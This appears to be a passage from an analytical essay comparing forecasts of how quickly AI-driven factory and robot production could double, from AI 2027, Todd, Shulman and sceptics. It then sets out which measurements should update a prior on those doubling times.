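The robot numbers imply faster growth than the doubling time. A million robots a month is 12 million a year, but in Denain and Rivière's scenario, humanoid production reaches only about 200,000 a year by the end of 2027. Going from that rate to 12 million a year within one year would require output to double every two months.

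AI 2027 assumes that superintelligent planners convert factories about five times as fast as in the Second World War. American tank output doubled about every eight months from 1941 to 1943, and at five times that pace, it would double in under two months. So AI 2027's robot numbers are plausible if the fivefold speed-up is right and parts makers keep up, but it describes the speed-up as a guess.

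Past expansions can't test that guess, because humans planned all of them. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* explains that sceptics expect a shortage of computing power to slow AI research, and the time needed to build factories to slow automation. AI 2027 rejects the first limit, so its AI systems are already superintelligent when factory building begins.

*AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), the next scenario from the same team at the AI Futures Project, is a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. World output still grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, according to a footnote that a reader quotes in the comments. That is about 7.6 doublings in ten years, or one every 16 months.

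*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes growth in Plan A as "roughly doubling every year", which would multiply output about 1,000-fold in a decade. But the 200-fold figure is safer, since it comes from the team's economic model.

A doubling every 16 months is almost the same as the central estimate for ordinary factories. But in Plan A, governments limit robot production, and according to the footnote, growth would otherwise be faster. The AI Futures Project therefore expects faster unrestricted growth than the prior implies. GDP also includes services that AI systems could provide without new factories, so it might grow faster than physical production.

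### Todd and Shulman

Benjamin Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* estimates that the world could make about a billion robots a year, perhaps in under five years, by converting car factories. To reach that rate in five years from the 10,000 robots a year he assumes at the start, output would have to double about every three and a half months.

Todd estimates robot-making capacity by weight. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, weighing 135 billion kilograms. If car plants could produce half that weight in robots, at 80 kilograms each, they could make about 840 million robots a year. That is about ten times the 80 million humanoids that Denain and Rivière's floor-space figures allow. Todd's estimate requires a converted plant to make about nine robots for every car it used to make. Robots have many small, precise joints, so floor space is probably a better guide than weight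 until someone has converted a plant.

One reader of Todd's post objects that factories are rarely the bottleneck. A large car plant depends on layers of suppliers that can fill a whole region. The reader compares robots to chip-making equipment and surgical robots, which companies make in small numbers, and expects scaling up to take 20 years. The need for suppliers is real, but 20 years looks too long if output of reducers, the scarcest parts, can grow at least tenfold in a few years, as Denain and Rivière think plausible.

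Todd also gives a lower bound of 30 per cent growth a year, because many large companies have sustained that rate. But those companies are successes, and the robotic-arm industry has grown much more slowly. Without conversion, going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take 17 years even if output doubled annually. Todd guesses that superintelligent AI could make the expansion 2 to 10 times faster than past ones. The prior's adjustment for automation is smaller, at 1.25 to 3.3 times faster.

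Carl Shulman, a researcher who made an early case for a rapid robot build-up in podcast interviews, also expects the number of machines to double in about a year or less. He bases this on the conversion of car plants, how quickly factories can repay their cost, and how fast living things reproduce.

### Sceptics

Some sceptics disagree more about when the expansion will start than about how fast it will go. A participant in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* thinks humanoid robots are nowhere near good enough. Once a fully capable prototype exists, he expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to reach 100 million to a billion affordable robots. Starting from 16,000 robots, the number made in 2025, the population would have to double every 8 to 19 months, which is within the prior's range for ordinary factories.

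The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree more deeply. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change the economy over decades, because companies, workers and institutions are slow to adopt any general-purpose technology. They don't give a doubling time for factories. Like the evidence from batteries and vaccines, theirs comes from past cases, but these are cases of technology adoption rather than factory expansion. For example, factory owners took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors, partly because they had to rearrange their plants.

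That history is good evidence about existing firms but weaker evidence about new plants designed for robots from the start, which have no old layout to change. Narayanan and Kapoor could still be right if safety rules, liability or mistrust keep people involved in most decisions, because that would prevent full automation.

Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026) also implies slower growth in the near term. In its "extreme change" scenario, GDP is 32 per cent higher by 2030. If that increase took four years, GDP would grow by about 7 per cent a year and, at that rate, double in about ten years. This is consistent with the prior, because an economy can grow at 7 per cent before full automation and much faster afterwards.

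| View | Doubling time | Based on | What would have to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | A year or less for the robot economy | Analogies and a guessed speed-up | AI planners convert factories five times as fast as wartime governments did |
| AI 2040: Plan A | 16 months for world GDP | An economic model | Governments limit robot production but still allow very fast growth |
| Todd | Under 4 months for robot output at first | Car-plant conversion | Plants make nine robots for each car given up, and suppliers keep pace |
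| Shulman | About a year or less for machines | Past conversions, payback times and biology | Robots can do nearly all the work of making robots |
| Asterisk's sceptic | 8–19 months for the number of robots | Judgement, with self-driving cars as an example | A capable prototype is still far off |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | None given; change takes decades | Past general-purpose technologies | People and institutions continue to set the pace |

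Several of these views agree with Binder's and with Davidson and Hadshar's estimates of about a year, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the people involved read and use each other's work. AI 2027 refers readers to Forethought's treatment of the industrial explosion and says it basically agrees. Davidson and Hadshar, who wrote Forethought's later paper, cite Todd for robot numbers.

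### When should measurements replace the prior?

The prior is so wide that even a rough measurement should quickly outweigh it. Suppose the first automated battery plants double their output every 10 months, and forecasters consider that figure accurate to within a factor of 1.5. On a logarithmic scale, the prior's uncertainty is about twice the measurement's. A standard Bayesian average weights each estimate by one over the square of its uncertainty, so the measurement gets about 80 per cent of the weight, and the combined estimate of the doubling time is 11 months.

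This works only if the measurement covers large plants at full output over more than one generation.

Current forecasts show no sign of an industrial explosion. The Economist's *Manufacturing’s ‘ChatGPT moment’ has arrived as AI transforms the factory* (2026) cites forecasts that 619,000 industrial robots will be installed in 2026 and that sales of automation equipment will grow by 3 to 4 per cent that year, after inflation, and by 6 to 7 per cent a year for the rest of the decade. At 7 per cent a year, sales would double in about ten years.

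Growth in output of one product can overstate how fast factories are multiplying. The number of AI chips produced is doubling roughly every year, according to 80,000 Hours, while advanced chipmaking capacity is doubling only about every five years. Chipmakers can make more AI chips by giving them a larger share of existing fabs.

The most useful early measurement would be the replication time of several identical automated plants. If the fourth battery plant reached full output within a year of groundbreaking, AI would probably be transferring know-how from one plant to the next, and the adjustment for automation should move towards 0.3 or below. If the fourth plant ramped up no faster than the second, an adjustment of 0.8 would be more reasonable.

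Delivery times would help estimate the whole-economy adjustment. Long waits for transformers and reducers, once robot makers had started ordering in bulk, would suggest that suppliers couldn't keep up and that the slowdown was closer to 3 than to 1.5. Output of machinery and metals should jump early, since both double within months in Binder's model. If their output was still growing by only a few per cent a year two years after full automation, the whole prior would be too fast.

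The number of EUV machines in use is the main figure to track for fabs. If AI-run suppliers allowed ASML to double its deliveries every year, the adjustment for fabs could fall towards 1.

Forecasters should also track how many hours of human work each new plant takes, including work at its suppliers. While that number remains high, the need for human labor still limits how fast factories can multiply, so the unadjusted records are a better guide than this prior.
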